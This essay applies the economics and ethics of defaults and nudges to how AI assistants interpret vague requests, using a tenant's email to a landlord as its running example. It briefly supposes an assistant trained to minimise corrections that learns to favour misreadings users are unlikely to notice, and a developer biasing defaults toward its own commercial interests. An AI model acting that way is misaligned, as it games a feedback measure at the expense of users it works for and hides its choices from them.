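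The rule can fail badly if tenants don't notice that they have the wrong email. Suppose instead that 60 tenants want the complaint and 40 want the repair request. The repair request is bland, so if the assistant writes that, only 12 of the 60 tenants who wanted the complaint correct it. The complaint demands money, so if the assistant writes that, 30 of the 40 who wanted the repair request correct it. The repair request produces fewer corrections but leaves 48 tenants with the wrong email, while the complaint leaves 10. Training an assistant to minimise corrections could therefore lead it to favour readings whose mistakes are hard to notice.

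Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, identify a related weakness in the rule. The rule leaves out the preferences of people who would keep whichever default they were given, even though the default determines what they get. In the example, this group includes every tenant who would send whichever email appeared.

### Making people choose

The main alternative is to set no default. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large American financial company that had required an active choice, though not as an experiment. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the company's 401(k) retirement plan. Only about 5% failed to return it, and the company treated them as having declined. The company then switched to telephone enrolment, and employees who did nothing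 stayed out of the plan.

Three months after joining the company, 69% of employees hired under the old system had enrolled, compared with 41% of those hired under the new telephone system. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. Employees under the telephone system took 30 months to reach the participation rate that the others had reached in three months.

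The deadline does not seem to have made people careless. On average, they chose savings rates close to those that similar colleagues had reached after 30 months under the telephone system. But the company switched from paper to telephone when it dropped the required choice, and the researchers had no data to separate the two effects. The company also made the plan more attractive at that time, for example by allowing loans, so the effect of active choice could be larger than the comparison suggests.

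To work out when active choice is best, Carroll and colleagues built a model in which an employee whose ideal savings rate is *s* loses

*L* = *κ*(*s* − *d*)²

in every period spent at the default rate *d*, where *κ* sets the size of the loss. The effort of switching varies from one period to the next, so waiting for a quiet week can be sensible. Employees with present bias wait too long, however. Active choice prevents this procrastination, but it forces some people to decide at a bad time.

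In the model, the best policy depends on how much people procrastinate and how widely their ideal rates vary. If they procrastinate a lot and want very different rates, the planner should require a choice. If they procrastinate little and want similar rates, a default near the middle is better. If they procrastinate little but want very different rates, the best default is towards one end of the range. People who want a rate near that end can wait for a convenient time to switch, while those who want a very different rate lose so much by keeping the default that they switch at once. This policy deliberately causes some opt-outs, contrary to Thaler and Sunstein's rule.

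Procrastination matters less for an email than for a pension, but the argument's other point still applies, because tenants who make the same short request may want very different things.

Carroll and colleagues also expect defaults to work better when the planner knows more than the people choosing. They think employees usually know how much they should save but often choose investments badly, so an employer could require a choice of savings rate and set a default for the investments. An assistant could similarly ask about the purpose of a request and use default readings for the wording. The tenant probably knows better whether a repair or a refund matters more, while the assistant may know better how to word the email. However, an undecided tenant may not have a ready answer about the purpose.

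### How much of the opt-out cost is real?

People stay with a default when the apparent opt-out cost outweighs the gain from leaving, but Goldin and Reck ask how much of that cost they would really suffer if they left. Let *G* be the gain from getting the best option, *c* the apparent opt-out cost and *π* the share of *c* that is a real burden. If a planner makes someone choose who would otherwise have stayed with the default, that person's welfare changes by

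*G* − *πc*

Suppose an employee would gain $100 from a better savings rate, but behaves as if switching cost $250. If the whole cost is real, making the employee choose leaves them $150 worse off. If only a fifth of it is real, the cost is $50 and the employee ends up $50 better off.

Goldin and Reck prove that if the planner can require active choice, doing so is the best policy when *π* is low enough for everyone and the worst when *π* is high enough. The only exception is when everyone prefers the same option, which the planner can then make the default.

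The value of *π* depends on why people stay. If they are sensibly avoiding effort, all of the cost is real and *π* is 1. If leaving never occurred to them, none of it is real and *π* is 0. If they have present bias and foresee their own delays, *π* equals *β*, the weight they give to the future.

Goldin and Reck applied the model to a company that added 50 cents to every dollar employees saved, up to 6% of salary. They estimated an average apparent opt-out cost of $2,028 for an employee earning $40,000. If more than 8% of that cost ($162) is real, the best policy is a default savings rate of 6%, which collects the full employer contribution and also minimises opt-outs. If less than 8% is real, the company should require employees to choose. At that employee's wage of about $19 an hour, $162 is more than eight hours' pay. Filling in the form usually takes less than an hour. Finding a good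 savings rate takes longer, but Goldin and Reck still think the real share is probably below 8%.

That favours active choice, but active choice is also the riskier policy. Compared with everyone getting their preferred rate without effort, the 6% default costs this employee the equivalent of $160 to $200, whatever the value of *π*. Active choice costs nothing if *π* is 0 but $1,760 if *π* is 1. A planner who considered every value of *π* equally likely would expect to lose 0.4% of earnings with the 6% default and 2.3% with active choice. These results also depend on people choosing well for themselves. If they save about 7% too little on average, active choice is no longer the best policy at any value of *π*.

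Nobody has estimated *π* for assistants. It should be low for a tenant who wants the complaint but never thinks to ask for it, because asking would take one sentence. It should be high for a tenant who knows about both emails, has no strong preference and finds questions tiresome. An assistant can also state its assumption, an option these pension models leave out. This can help the first tenant without making the second one answer anything.

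### Small costs and few options

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, find that minimising opt-outs is a better rule than these results might suggest. They study what happens as the effort of opting out becomes very small. When people can choose from a continuous range, such as any savings rate from 0% to 15%, each person who accepts the default avoids that effort but usually ends up slightly away from their ideal. If people judge the effort correctly, the loss from missing their ideal is on average a third of the benefit from avoiding the effort, so accepting the default does more good than harm.

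People who exaggerate the effort also accept defaults that are further from their ideal. Let *η* be a person's opt-out cost relative to the average, and suppose they behave as if leaving were 1/*β* times as costly as it is. In choosing a default, the planner should then give that person's acceptance a weight of

*η* × (1 − 1/(3*β*))

The weight becomes negative when *β* is below one third, that is, when people exaggerate the effort more than threefold. If everyone does this, the planner should maximise opt-outs instead of minimising them.

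When there are only a few separate options, the weight is *η*, which is always positive. The planner should then aim for few opt-outs even if people greatly exaggerate the effort of opting out. This is because if opting out takes almost no effort and the options differ noticeably, people who want another option will opt out, so those who accept the default already have what they want.

The tenant's choice between a repair request and a complaint is of this kind, but the result supports guessing the more popular email only if apparent opt-out costs are small. A tenant who never thinks of the complaint behaves as if the opt-out cost were enormous. The model also assumes that people put effort into carrying out their choice, not into working out what they want, so it fits an undecided tenant less well than one who knows about both emails and has a preference.

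### Learning what the default is

To leave a default sensibly, a person first has to learn what it is and how it compares with the alternatives. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) call this effort an information cost and distinguish it from the mechanical cost of making the change. The two costs are roughly the mental and physical effort of leaving a default.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that when it is hard to learn about the options, people may opt out of a default on a hunch, although many researchers assume that people who lack information will stay with it. They call defaults that people leave in this way "slippery". In their account, about 60% of employees opted out of a default contribution of zero, and a similar share opted out of the common 3% default, mostly without the information they needed to choose well. Opting out is therefore weak evidence that the default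 was wrong for someone or that their new choice is better.

An assistant's draft could also be a slippery default. If the application has a button that generates another answer, the tenant can reject the draft with one click, but judging it requires some idea of what tenants can reasonably ask for. A tenant who finds the repair request too soft might ask for "something stronger" and get a threat of legal action, without learning that they could simply have asked for a rent reduction. A developer would be wrong to treat that correction as an informed preference.

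### Filling gaps in contracts

Courts face a similar problem when a contract doesn't cover the point in dispute. If a seller and a buyer never agreed who pays for storage, a judge may have to supply a term. As Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe it, the traditional economic view is that the law should supply the term the parties would have chosen, which saves them the time and money of writing it down. Since parties differ, this should be the term most of them would want, known as a majoritarian default. An assistant follows the same principle when it writes the repair request because most tenants want one.

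In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a different approach, the penalty default, which is a term that at least one party would not want and so has a reason to speak up about. The standard illustration is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement, which kept the mill idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the mill's owners had not made clear how much depended on the delivery. This rule gives customers with unusually much at stake a reason to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

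A penalty default works only if people know about it. Goldin and Reck imagine a law that taxes an estate at 100% when someone dies without a will. Nearly everyone who had heard of this law would write a will, but the heirs of anyone who hadn't would get nothing. An assistant would do similar harm if it wrote, without comment, an email that few tenants could want, because some tenants would send it.

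A visible gap is a gentler version of the same idea. The assistant can write the complaint but leave a marked blank for the amount of rent the tenant wants back, which makes the email awkward to send until the tenant decides. The assistant goes further if it asks a clarifying question and leaves the whole email unwritten.

The analogy is weaker when the tenant has no information to reveal. The mill's owners knew what a delay would cost them, but a tenant may not know that rent reductions exist. In that case, leaving a blank helps only if the assistant also explains what could go in it.

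### Ten preferences and one question

A majoritarian reading repeatedly disadvantages the same people, namely those who want something unusual. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this problem for generative AI. A user has *n* yes-or-no preferences about the result and belongs to one of two groups with opposite typical preferences. Each of the user's preferences has the same probability *p* of departing from the group's. The assistant knows how common each group is but not which group this user belongs to. It asks about *k* of the preferences and guesses the rest, getting *B* of them wrong. The user's utility is

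*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*

so answering a question costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

The assistant cannot ask directly which group a user belongs to. Park and colleagues give the example of one group that prefers long, polite emails and another that prefers short, direct ones. Users may not respond well when asked whether they want a polite email, but they can say whether it should begin with a greeting. Because preferences within a group are related, the answer also helps the assistant guess the user's other preferences.

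Suppose the landlord email has ten such details (*n* = 10), including whether to mention the rent, set a deadline or refer to the lease. Of the tenants, 70% belong to a group that typically wants a friendly repair request and 30% to a group that typically wants a formal complaint. Each preference has a 10% chance of departing from the group's. (These numbers are invented.)

If the assistant asks nothing, it does best by following the majority on all ten details. Majority tenants then get one wrong guess on average and a utility of 9. Minority tenants get nine wrong guesses and a utility of 1. The mean utility is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6.

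If the assistant asks one question, it should use the answer to infer the tenant's group, then guess the other nine details to match. Nine tenants in ten give the answer typical of their group. For them, the assistant makes 0.9 wrong guesses on average, so the utility is 10 − 1 − 0.9 = 8.1. The tenth gives an unusual answer, so the assistant picks the wrong group and makes 8.1 wrong guesses on average, for a utility of 10 − 1 − 8.1 = 0.9. The average utility in each group is 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.38.

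The table extends the calculation to two and three questions.

| Questions | Majority users | Minority users | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 6.60 |
| 1 | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 7.14 | 5.98 | 6.79 |
| 3 | 6.14 | 6.14 | 6.14 |

Asking one question gives the highest mean result. A second question burdens the user more than it helps the assistant. It is particularly bad for minority tenants, because the assistant goes back to the majority's reading when the two answers point to different groups.

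Asking one question lowers majority tenants' utility by 1.62 on average and raises minority tenants' utility by 6.38. A developer who polled users on whether they liked being asked might therefore hear more complaints than thanks, even though the question raises average utility.

Asking loses its advantage if the majority is large enough or the answers reveal too little. With the other numbers unchanged, not asking gives a higher mean once the majority exceeds about 80% of tenants, or once the chance of an unusual preference exceeds about 19%. If the majority is 90%, asking one question never raises the mean for an email with ten details. Park and colleagues conclude that an assistant that maximises average utility will systematically underserve small groups, even when a question would reveal their preferences almost perfectly.

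### When equality counts

A developer might accept lower average utility in return for a more equal result. Park and colleagues represent the developer's dislike of inequality with a number *γ*. When *γ* is 0, only average utility counts. As *γ* rises, users with low utility count for more.

A developer's moderate dislike of inequality among users can justify having the assistant ask more questions, but a stronger dislike can make it best to ask none. In the extreme case, the developer cares only about the worst-off users. However many questions the assistant asks, it may still guess all of an unlucky user's remaining preferences wrong, and that user will also have spent effort answering.

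Inequality aversion also affects which reading the assistant should pick. When only the average counts, it should choose the more likely group and follow that group's preferences on every detail it has not asked about. When equality counts, it may do better to mix the two groups' preferences, for example with a friendly repair request that also mentions the rent. Fewer tenants then get an email that is wrong in every respect. However, the model scores each detail separately, so it does not account for whether a mixed email is coherent. A note that thanks the landlord warmly and then threatens to withhold rent could please neither group.

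Park and colleagues tested the theory on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as disliked, and set the penalty for asking a question at 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong guess. Average utility was highest with four questions. The best number rose to nine and then ten as they increased *γ*.

The last part of this result is hard to reconcile with the set-up. Everyone likes exactly two types, so nine answers reveal the tenth, and asking a tenth question can only lower utility. If an assistant asked nothing and guessed that each person disliked all ten types, it would be wrong about two, and everyone would have a utility of 8. Asking all ten questions gives everyone 10 − 10 × 0.3 = 7. The sushi data therefore provide little support for asking more questions to reduce inequality, although the theoretical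 result does not depend on those data.

The model also assumes that the assistant knows exactly how common each preference is, that every user finds questions equally burdensome, and that no one corrects a wrong guess. In practice, a tenant who spots a mistake can fix it with one message, so the value of asking depends on how many mistakes tenants notice.

### What an unnoticed error costs

In *Deciding by Default* (2013), Sunstein recommends weighing the burden of making decisions against the harm from errors. A question takes the tenant's time even if the assistant would have guessed correctly, while a guess causes trouble only if it is wrong. This comparison depends on noticing errors, as an invented example shows.

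Suppose the assistant guesses the wrong purpose 30% of the time. An error costs the tenant 2 minutes if they notice it before sending the email, and 10 minutes if they don't. Answering a question takes 1 minute and always settles the matter. If *e* is the chance of a wrong guess and *q* is the share of errors that tenants notice, the average cost of guessing silently is

*e* × (2*q* + 10(1 − *q*))

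If tenants notice half the errors, silent guessing loses 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 minutes per request, so asking is better. If they notice 90%, it loses 0.3 × 2.8 = 0.84 minutes, so guessing is better. Asking and guessing are equal when tenants notice about 83% of errors.

Suppose the assistant states its assumption in a sentence that takes 0.1 minutes to read. If this raises the share of errors noticed from 50% to 90%, the total loss is 0.1 + 0.84 = 0.94 minutes. That is slightly better than asking and much better than guessing silently.

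The table shows what happens when one input changes at a time. All costs are in minutes per request.

| Change | Guess silently | State the assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tenants notice 90% of errors without help | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Stating the assumption raises noticing only to 70% | 1.80 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| The guess is wrong 10% of the time | 0.60 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
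| The guess is wrong 50% of the time | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| An unnoticed error costs 60 minutes | 9.30 | 2.44 | 1.00 |
| The assistant sends the email itself, so every error costs 10 minutes | 3.00 | 3.10 | 1.00 |
| After a question, 10% of emails are still wrong and tenants notice half of these | 1.80 | 0.94 | 1.60 |

In the first row, stating the assumption and asking are practically tied, because the difference between 0.94 and 1.00 is less than four seconds. Stating the assumption beats silent guessing if it raises the share of errors noticed by more than about 4 percentage points, but it beats asking only if it raises that share above 87.5%. The most important number in the example, how many more misreadings people notice when an assistant states its assumption, is also one of the least certain because no study has measured it.

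The case for asking gets stronger as wrong guesses become more common or more serious, and asking is clearly best when the assistant acts before the tenant can check. The last row allows for errors that remain after asking, because a question can miss something and people check the result less carefully after answering one. Even a fairly small number of these errors makes it better there to guess and state the assumption.

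If the assistant does guess, the same method can help it pick a reading. Suppose 60% of tenants want the complaint and 40% want a repair. A tenant who wanted a complaint and sends the repair request by mistake loses 10 minutes writing a second email. A tenant who wanted a repair and sends the complaint loses 60 minutes calming an angry landlord. Tenants notice half of the errors of each kind, and lose 2 minutes when they do.

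Writing the repair request then wastes 0.6 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10) = 3.6 minutes on average, and writing the complaint wastes 0.4 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 60) = 12.4. If wasted time is all that counts, the assistant should write the repair request even though most tenants want the complaint, leaving aside any default a developer might choose for moral reasons. Asking a one-minute question would take less time than either guess wastes on average, but an assistant working through a queue overnight may have nobody to ask.

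## Do the ethical objections to nudging apply to default readings?

A reading that saves tenants time on average may still wrong them if the assistant had no right to decide what their email was for. Philosophers have raised similar complaints about nudges since Thaler and Sunstein's book came out in 2008. Some say that nudges undermine autonomy or dignity, others that they manipulate people or give too much power to whoever designs them. An overview of the debate, quoted in Experientia's *The ethics of nudging*, concludes that these objections do not rule out nudging as a whole but help in judging particular nudges. The landlord email is a useful case to judge because it resembles a pension default in some respects and a misheard instruction in others.

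### If some default is unavoidable

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known defence of nudging is that anyone who offers choices has to arrange them in some way. The dishes on a cafeteria counter have to go in some order, and an employee who ignores the pension form has to end up either in the plan or out of it. If any arrangement will influence people, choosing a good one seems to wrong nobody.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) disagrees with this argument. He thinks people always choose in some setting, but it does not follow that someone must design that setting. Many old towns grew street by street without a plan, and calling the result "urban planning" would stretch the term. Sunstein stretches "choice architecture" in the same way when he applies it to a sunny day or a full moon. Koralus adds that many choices come out much the same however the options are presented,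 so even the influence of presentation is sometimes avoidable.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept part of the defence. In a 2010 article that Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they agree that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they object to planned influence even where chance would have distorted the choice just as much, because "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". They are more favourable to requiring people to make an active choice, which doesn't push them either way.

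An assistant can avoid a default more easily than a canteen manager can, because it can ask the tenant what the email is for, while the manager cannot ask every diner where the fruit should go. The assistant still cannot ask about everything, since even a short email has dozens of details. The argument that defaults are unavoidable therefore justifies default readings of minor details, and of requests that an agent handles while the user is asleep. It does little to justify silently picking the purpose of an email while the tenant is at the keyboard.

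Some default readings are also unplanned. A model may write repair requests out of a habit left over from training. Hausman and Welch's complaint does not seem to apply, because nobody is imposing their will. That changes once the developer discovers the habit, because keeping it is then a decision, and tenants could fairly ask for the reason.

### Is a guess manipulation?

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, worries that nudges get people to act on something they would not accept as a reason. People tend to take the snacks that come first in the line, though nobody thinks a snack is better because it comes first. He compares this with car buyers who add an expensive radio when they buy the car, though they would never pay that much for the same radio a day later. When someone points this out, the buyers try to be more consistent, which suggests that they do not endorse the way they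 decided.

Hausman and Welch think that people in such cases lose control over their own evaluations and deliberation, and that this can be worse than losing options. A driver who has to wear a seat belt by law knows about the law and can still disagree with it. If subliminal messages on television could make people brush their teeth, viewers wouldn't know about the influence and so couldn't disagree with it.

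The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports little agreement among philosophers on how to tell when influence is manipulation, least of all for nudges. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, describes manipulation as getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do, and says it is hard to separate from persuasion. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), he distinguishes nudges that only give people more or better information, many of which seem unobjectionable, from nudges that work in other ways.

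A sincere guess at someone's meaning does not fit these descriptions well. A waiter who mishears "sole" as "soup" has made a mistake but has not manipulated anyone. According to Hausman and Welch, people who exploit flaws in others' judgement aim to replace that judgement with their own. A developer who trains an assistant to work out what users mean is trying to carry out the users' judgement. If the assistant writes a repair request for the tenant because most tenants want one, the guess may be wrong, but it was made for the tenant's sake.

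This defence depends on the guess being sincere. If the developer knows that most tenants want the complaint, but chooses the repair request because so few people send it back, the developer is relying on tenants' inattention. The case is harder to describe if nobody intended this and the assistant picked up the habit from being trained to minimise corrections. There may then be no manipulator, but the tenant has no more control than if there were one.

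How much control the tenant loses also depends on why they keep the draft. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, considers inertia compatible with autonomy as long as people recognise the choice and know they can opt out, because those who strongly object will opt out. By this standard, a tenant who knows about both emails but can't be bothered to switch has kept their autonomy, while one who has never thought of the complaint has not, even if the assistant guessed in good faith.

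### Better off by whose judgement?

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", a condition meant to stop choice architects from imposing their own idea of a good life. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, the economist Robert Sugden argues that they use the phrase in two senses. The first applies to a wide range of nudges but no longer rules out paternalism. The second is closer to saying that people want to make the choice the nudge favours, which is true in far fewer cases than Thaler and Sunstein have in mind.

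Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, responds by separating three kinds of chooser. Some already know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it, as when an assistant writes a repair request for a tenant who has decided on a repair. Others struggle with self-control, like a tenant who keeps sending angry emails and regretting them. A third group, which includes the undecided tenant, would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or form their preference because of the nudge.

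In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (2018), Collins quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose employer enrols her by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers that plan, but if the default had been a different one, she would have been just as content with it. Mary's judgement therefore cannot show which default was better for her, because she would favour whichever one she got.

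For such cases, Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people actively choose. A developer could explain both emails to a sample of tenants, let them choose, and make the more popular email the default. Sugden (2017) was not persuaded by Sunstein's reply. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarizes his answer as saying that we cannot use preferences that depend on context to decide which context to adopt. The same problem seems to affect the sample of tenants, since people who have just read an explanation of rent reductions will be thinking about money.

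Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, abandons the test. If people construct their preferences while choosing, he argues, they have no hidden true preference for a nudge to satisfy, and they may be equally satisfied with whichever option the nudge leads them to choose. He would justify nudges by rules of thumb about what is good for most people. A canteen can put fruit in front of chocolate mousse because fruit is healthier, health is good, and mousse has no other generally important benefit. The manager doesn't need to know anything about a particular diner, since anyone who wants the mousse can still take it.

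These rules work for the canteen because hardly anyone disputes them. For the landlord email, "Don't start a dispute if a polite request will do" sounds sensible, but so does "Claim the money you are owed", and the two would lead to different emails. Rules of thumb can settle some other ambiguities, such as whether "clean up my desktop" means deleting every file.

Bovens offers another partial standard. He would hesitate to call a new preference genuine if it disappears without the nudge or clashes with the person's other preferences. By this standard, a tenant's wish for the rent reduction is more likely to be genuine if they still want it a month later and generally stand up for their rights than if they forget it within days. But a developer can apply the standard only afterwards, and only to tenants it can follow over time. When it chooses the default, it can't defend the choice just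 by pointing to satisfied users.

### What a short request authorises

Sunstein has argued that requiring a choice can itself be paternalistic, because some people would rather leave the decision to someone else. Koralus, though critical of nudging, agrees that too many decisions can paralyse people.

Bovens thinks that people who pick their own nudger have little to complain about. Someone might choose a partner partly because that partner puts the healthy food at the front of the fridge, or take a job at a company that openly looks after its staff in this way. He is less sure that voters can give a government the same permission, since a minority may not want it to interfere.

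Perhaps the best defence of default readings is that the user has asked the assistant to fill in the details. This defence is much weaker for defaults in pension plans. A tenant who types nine words and expects a finished email is leaving the rest to the assistant, just as someone who asks a colleague to pick up a sandwich is leaving the choice to the colleague. Questions about bread, butter and pickles would be irritating, and a person who gets cheese when they would have preferred ham has no serious grievance.

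The permission has limits, though. The colleague can't spend £40 on the sandwich. For an assistant, the most important limit may be that the permission covers only what the user knew they were leaving open. The tenant can see that the request doesn't specify a greeting, so the assistant can reasonably choose one. But a tenant who has never heard of rent reductions doesn't know that the request leaves open whether to claim one, so it is hard to see how they could have left that decision to the assistant.

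The consequences of a reading matter too, as does the user's relationship with the assistant. A user who asks for a draft of an email has not given the assistant permission to send it. A tenant who picked an assistant because it handles vague requests well resembles the person who chose a partner, while an employee who must use whatever assistant the company bought is closer to the minority who did not want the government to nudge them.

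### Whose interests the reading serves

A tenant who leaves gaps in a request presumably expects the assistant to fill them for the tenant's benefit. Sunstein accepts that some nudges are wrong because of their purpose. In a passage that Koralus quotes, his examples include entrenching the current government and helping powerful private groups. An AI company also has interests. It may earn more when conversations are longer, or when an answer leads users to an advertiser. If it found that formal complaints led to weeks of follow-up questions about rent law, it would have a reason to favour complaints whether or not tenants wanted them, and a tenant would receive the same email as if the assistant had sincerely guessed that they wanted a complaint.

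Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes the related objection that citizens find it harder to keep nudges under individual and democratic control than taxes or mandates, because nudges are less conspicuous. On this view, the government's power to nudge is objectionable in itself, even if the government uses it kindly.

Voters can remove a government, but tenants can switch to another assistant only if they notice something to object to, and a rival trained on similar text may have the same habit. One company's decision also reaches many people. A letting agent who talks tenants out of complaining affects a few dozen households, whereas ChatGPT handles billions of messages a day. A small change in how it reads a common request could alter thousands of emails before anyone outside the company noticed. Koralus adds that centrally set criteria give outsiders something to exploit, and that agencies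 already sell services for getting clients into ChatGPT's answers.

To guard against hidden influence, Bovens thinks a watchful person must be able to detect each particular nudge. A general announcement that the government uses nudges would not be enough, because it could make the same announcement about subliminal images. In a canteen, a watchful person can see that the fruit is in front and guess why, even without a sign, whereas nobody can see a subliminal image without special equipment.

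The landlord email comes close to failing this test. Even a watchful tenant could not tell from the draft whether the assistant inferred something from the conversation, fell back on a habit or followed a company's instruction. The tenant could ask the assistant what it assumed, but the answer might be incomplete. Researchers could send the same request thousands of times and look for patterns, but Bovens finds a similar check by experts insufficient because he thinks people should be able to unmask manipulation themselves.

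### Dinner, flights and moral causes

Some animal advocates want developers to choose defaults for moral reasons. They complain that when people ask for a quick dinner idea, assistants tend to suggest shrimp, salmon or chicken, and that holiday plans tend to include a flight. In their view, these answers are no more neutral than a lentil curry or a train journey would be, because they repeat common habits that harm animals and the climate. If the user has stated no preference, the advocates want the assistant to suggest a plant-based dish, say why, and offer a version with meat.

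The advocates' case rests partly on the number of people affected. Suppose an assistant has 500 million users and 1% of them ask for a recipe each day. If half of these requests allow a plant-based answer, and the new default replaces 30% of those meals with plant-based ones, it would change 750,000 meals a day, or about 274 million a year. At one animal for every 30 meals, it would spare about 9 million animals a year. The advocates consider these assumptions conservative, but the 30% is a guess about how people would respond to an assistant's recipes. At 3%, the total would be about 900,000 animals a year.

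The main objection to a plant-based default is that someone who asks for a dinner recipe authorises the assistant to pick a dish they would probably like, not to use the choice to improve the world. Bovens is least worried about nudges that help people do what they want overall, and more worried about those that benefit society but may leave the person worse off. A plant-based default falls into the second group for anyone who would rather have had chicken. Hausman's rules of thumb do not justify it either, because they concern what is good for the person choosing.

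People also disagree about which moral views an assistant should promote. One suggestion is to follow expert opinion, perhaps in proportion to how many experts hold each view. If 60% of ethicists thought people should avoid meat, the assistant would suggest plant-based meals for 60% of vague dinner requests. Two people with identical requests could then receive different moral guidance by chance. And if developers are allowed to use defaults to promote vegetarian food, an authoritarian government could use them to discourage dissent, a danger that advocates of such defaults acknowledge.

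The advocates have a good reply to part of this. Following the user's likely wish is not neutral, because people's wishes partly reflect what shops sell and which recipes they have already seen. The policy also gives no weight to the animals, which cannot correct the assistant. Assistants already consider harm to others when they refuse to help with a scam. The dispute is about harms that are legal, common and contested, where people usually expect to make up their own minds.

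The landlord email raises the same issue outside animal welfare. A developer who believes that tenants should stand up for their rights might make the complaint the default, while one who cares more about good relations between tenants and landlords might choose the repair request. Either would be using the tenant's email to promote a cause. The case for moral defaults is most convincing when the user would be equally happy with either answer. A person who wants "something quick with rice" may not mind whether it contains chickpeas or chicken, so the assistant can suggest a plant-based dish and explain why with little inconvenience to them. If the user probably does mind, the assistant should follow their likely wish, and it can still mention the alternative.

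### Four tests of a default

Supporters of nudging have turned some of these objections into conditions. In Joly Chock's summary, Thaler and Sunstein accept intentional nudges that preserve people's options, are easy to resist, are transparent and aim at people's welfare. Lemken reviewed 61 studies of defaults alongside the ethical literature to find features that make a default more legitimate. The table applies four of these features to the landlord email.

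| Test | Repair request with no comment | Repair request that mentions the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility: can the tenant tell there was a choice? | Not from the draft | Yes, if they read the sentence |
| Easy exit: can they get the other email cheaply? | Yes, if they think of it | Yes |
| Disclosed purpose: do they know why they got this one? | No | Only if the assistant also gives the true reason |
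| Fit to the person: does the reading suit this tenant? | Only if the guess is right | Only if the guess is right |

A silent reading most clearly fails the test of visibility. It resembles a buffet in Lemken's review where diners had to ask staff for butter and took 0.3 packets each, compared with 0.7 when butter was on offer. Lemken considers poor visibility most serious when a choice is rare, because people who face a choice often can learn from the results. A programmer may discover an assistant's habits within a week, but a tenant who writes to a landlord about the heating once in ten years may have little chance to do so.

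Opting out looks easy, since the tenant can get a complaint by sending one more message. Lemken classed an opt-out as costly if it took more than a minute, cost more than the equivalent of €1 or was not feasible for everybody. But that minute covers only the time needed to act on a decision to opt out. The definition leaves out the work of reaching that decision, which is nearly all the difficulty for a tenant who has not thought of a complaint.

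Disclosing a default's purpose protects people from influence they would reject. Most experiments find that disclosure reduces a default's effect only slightly, so a developer can't easily argue that it would make the default useless.

Tailoring defaults to the person reduces wrong guesses, which especially helps people with unusual wishes, but it can make the other tests harder to pass. In a pension experiment that Lemken describes, 60% of people followed a default investment matched to their age, while 42% followed a standard one. People who come to trust tailored defaults more than their own judgement depend on someone else to set those defaults correctly.

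Koralus objects that tailoring also makes it harder for a community to hold anyone to account. A tenants' association could notice and protest if every tenant received the repair request, but its members would have no shared experience to discuss if each received a reading based on private memories. Koralus expects a general warning that an AI may contain nudges to be about as useful as a cookie banner.

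### Assistants that prompt reflection

Koralus would prefer assistants that help people examine their own choices, as a philosophy tutor does by raising the important questions about a topic and leaving students to reach their own view. In his account, a judgement is a person's own if it would hold up under a suitable range of questions, whoever asked them. He imagines a hurried customer who would normally order fish and vegetables but sees a large sign for the most popular dish in the area and orders that for fear of missing out. The customer would reject this reason after some thought, so the sign has interfered with their judgement, even though it was truthful and removed no option.

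An assistant built on this model might ask the tenant, "If the heating works again tomorrow, will you still want money for the past three weeks?" This does more than "Repair or money back?" because it helps the tenant work out what they want. Undecided tenants have the most to gain from it, while a tenant who already knows they want a repair may find it annoying.

Koralus accepts that endless questions would paralyse people, and that someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't need to consider whether there is better company elsewhere. But someone still has to select the questions, and he concedes that a sophist can superficially resemble a philosopher. Asking about fairness points the user towards the complaint, while asking about next year's lease points them towards the repair request. He proposes that users control their own assistants and choose among competing sets of questions. He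 outlines the features such a system would need but does not test one, so it remains unclear whether people would tolerate it for everyday requests.

There is also a longer-term reason to encourage reflection. Bovens fears that constant nudging may leave people less able to run their own lives, an effect he calls infantilisation. Koralus suggests that something similar happened when employers promised fixed pensions. Employees had little need to plan, which probably left them less able to adapt when those schemes disappeared. Bovens also allows that nudges might teach good habits, and thinks evidence is needed to judge which effect is greater. If an assistant always fills in the purpose of a tenant's emails, the tenant might stop asking what they want to achieve, or might learn from the drafts what tenants can ask for.

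### Which objections carry over

The charge of manipulation is weaker when the assistant's guess is sincere, because it is trying to do what the tenant asked. The objection to deciding for people is also weaker, since users invite an assistant to fill gaps in their requests, while few employees invite their employer to decide for them. But users more clearly invite the assistant to choose an email's wording than its purpose.

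The difficulty with "as judged by themselves" applies fully to undecided users. An email that helps to form a tenant's wish will usually satisfy it, so the tenant's approval is weak evidence about whether another reading would have been better.

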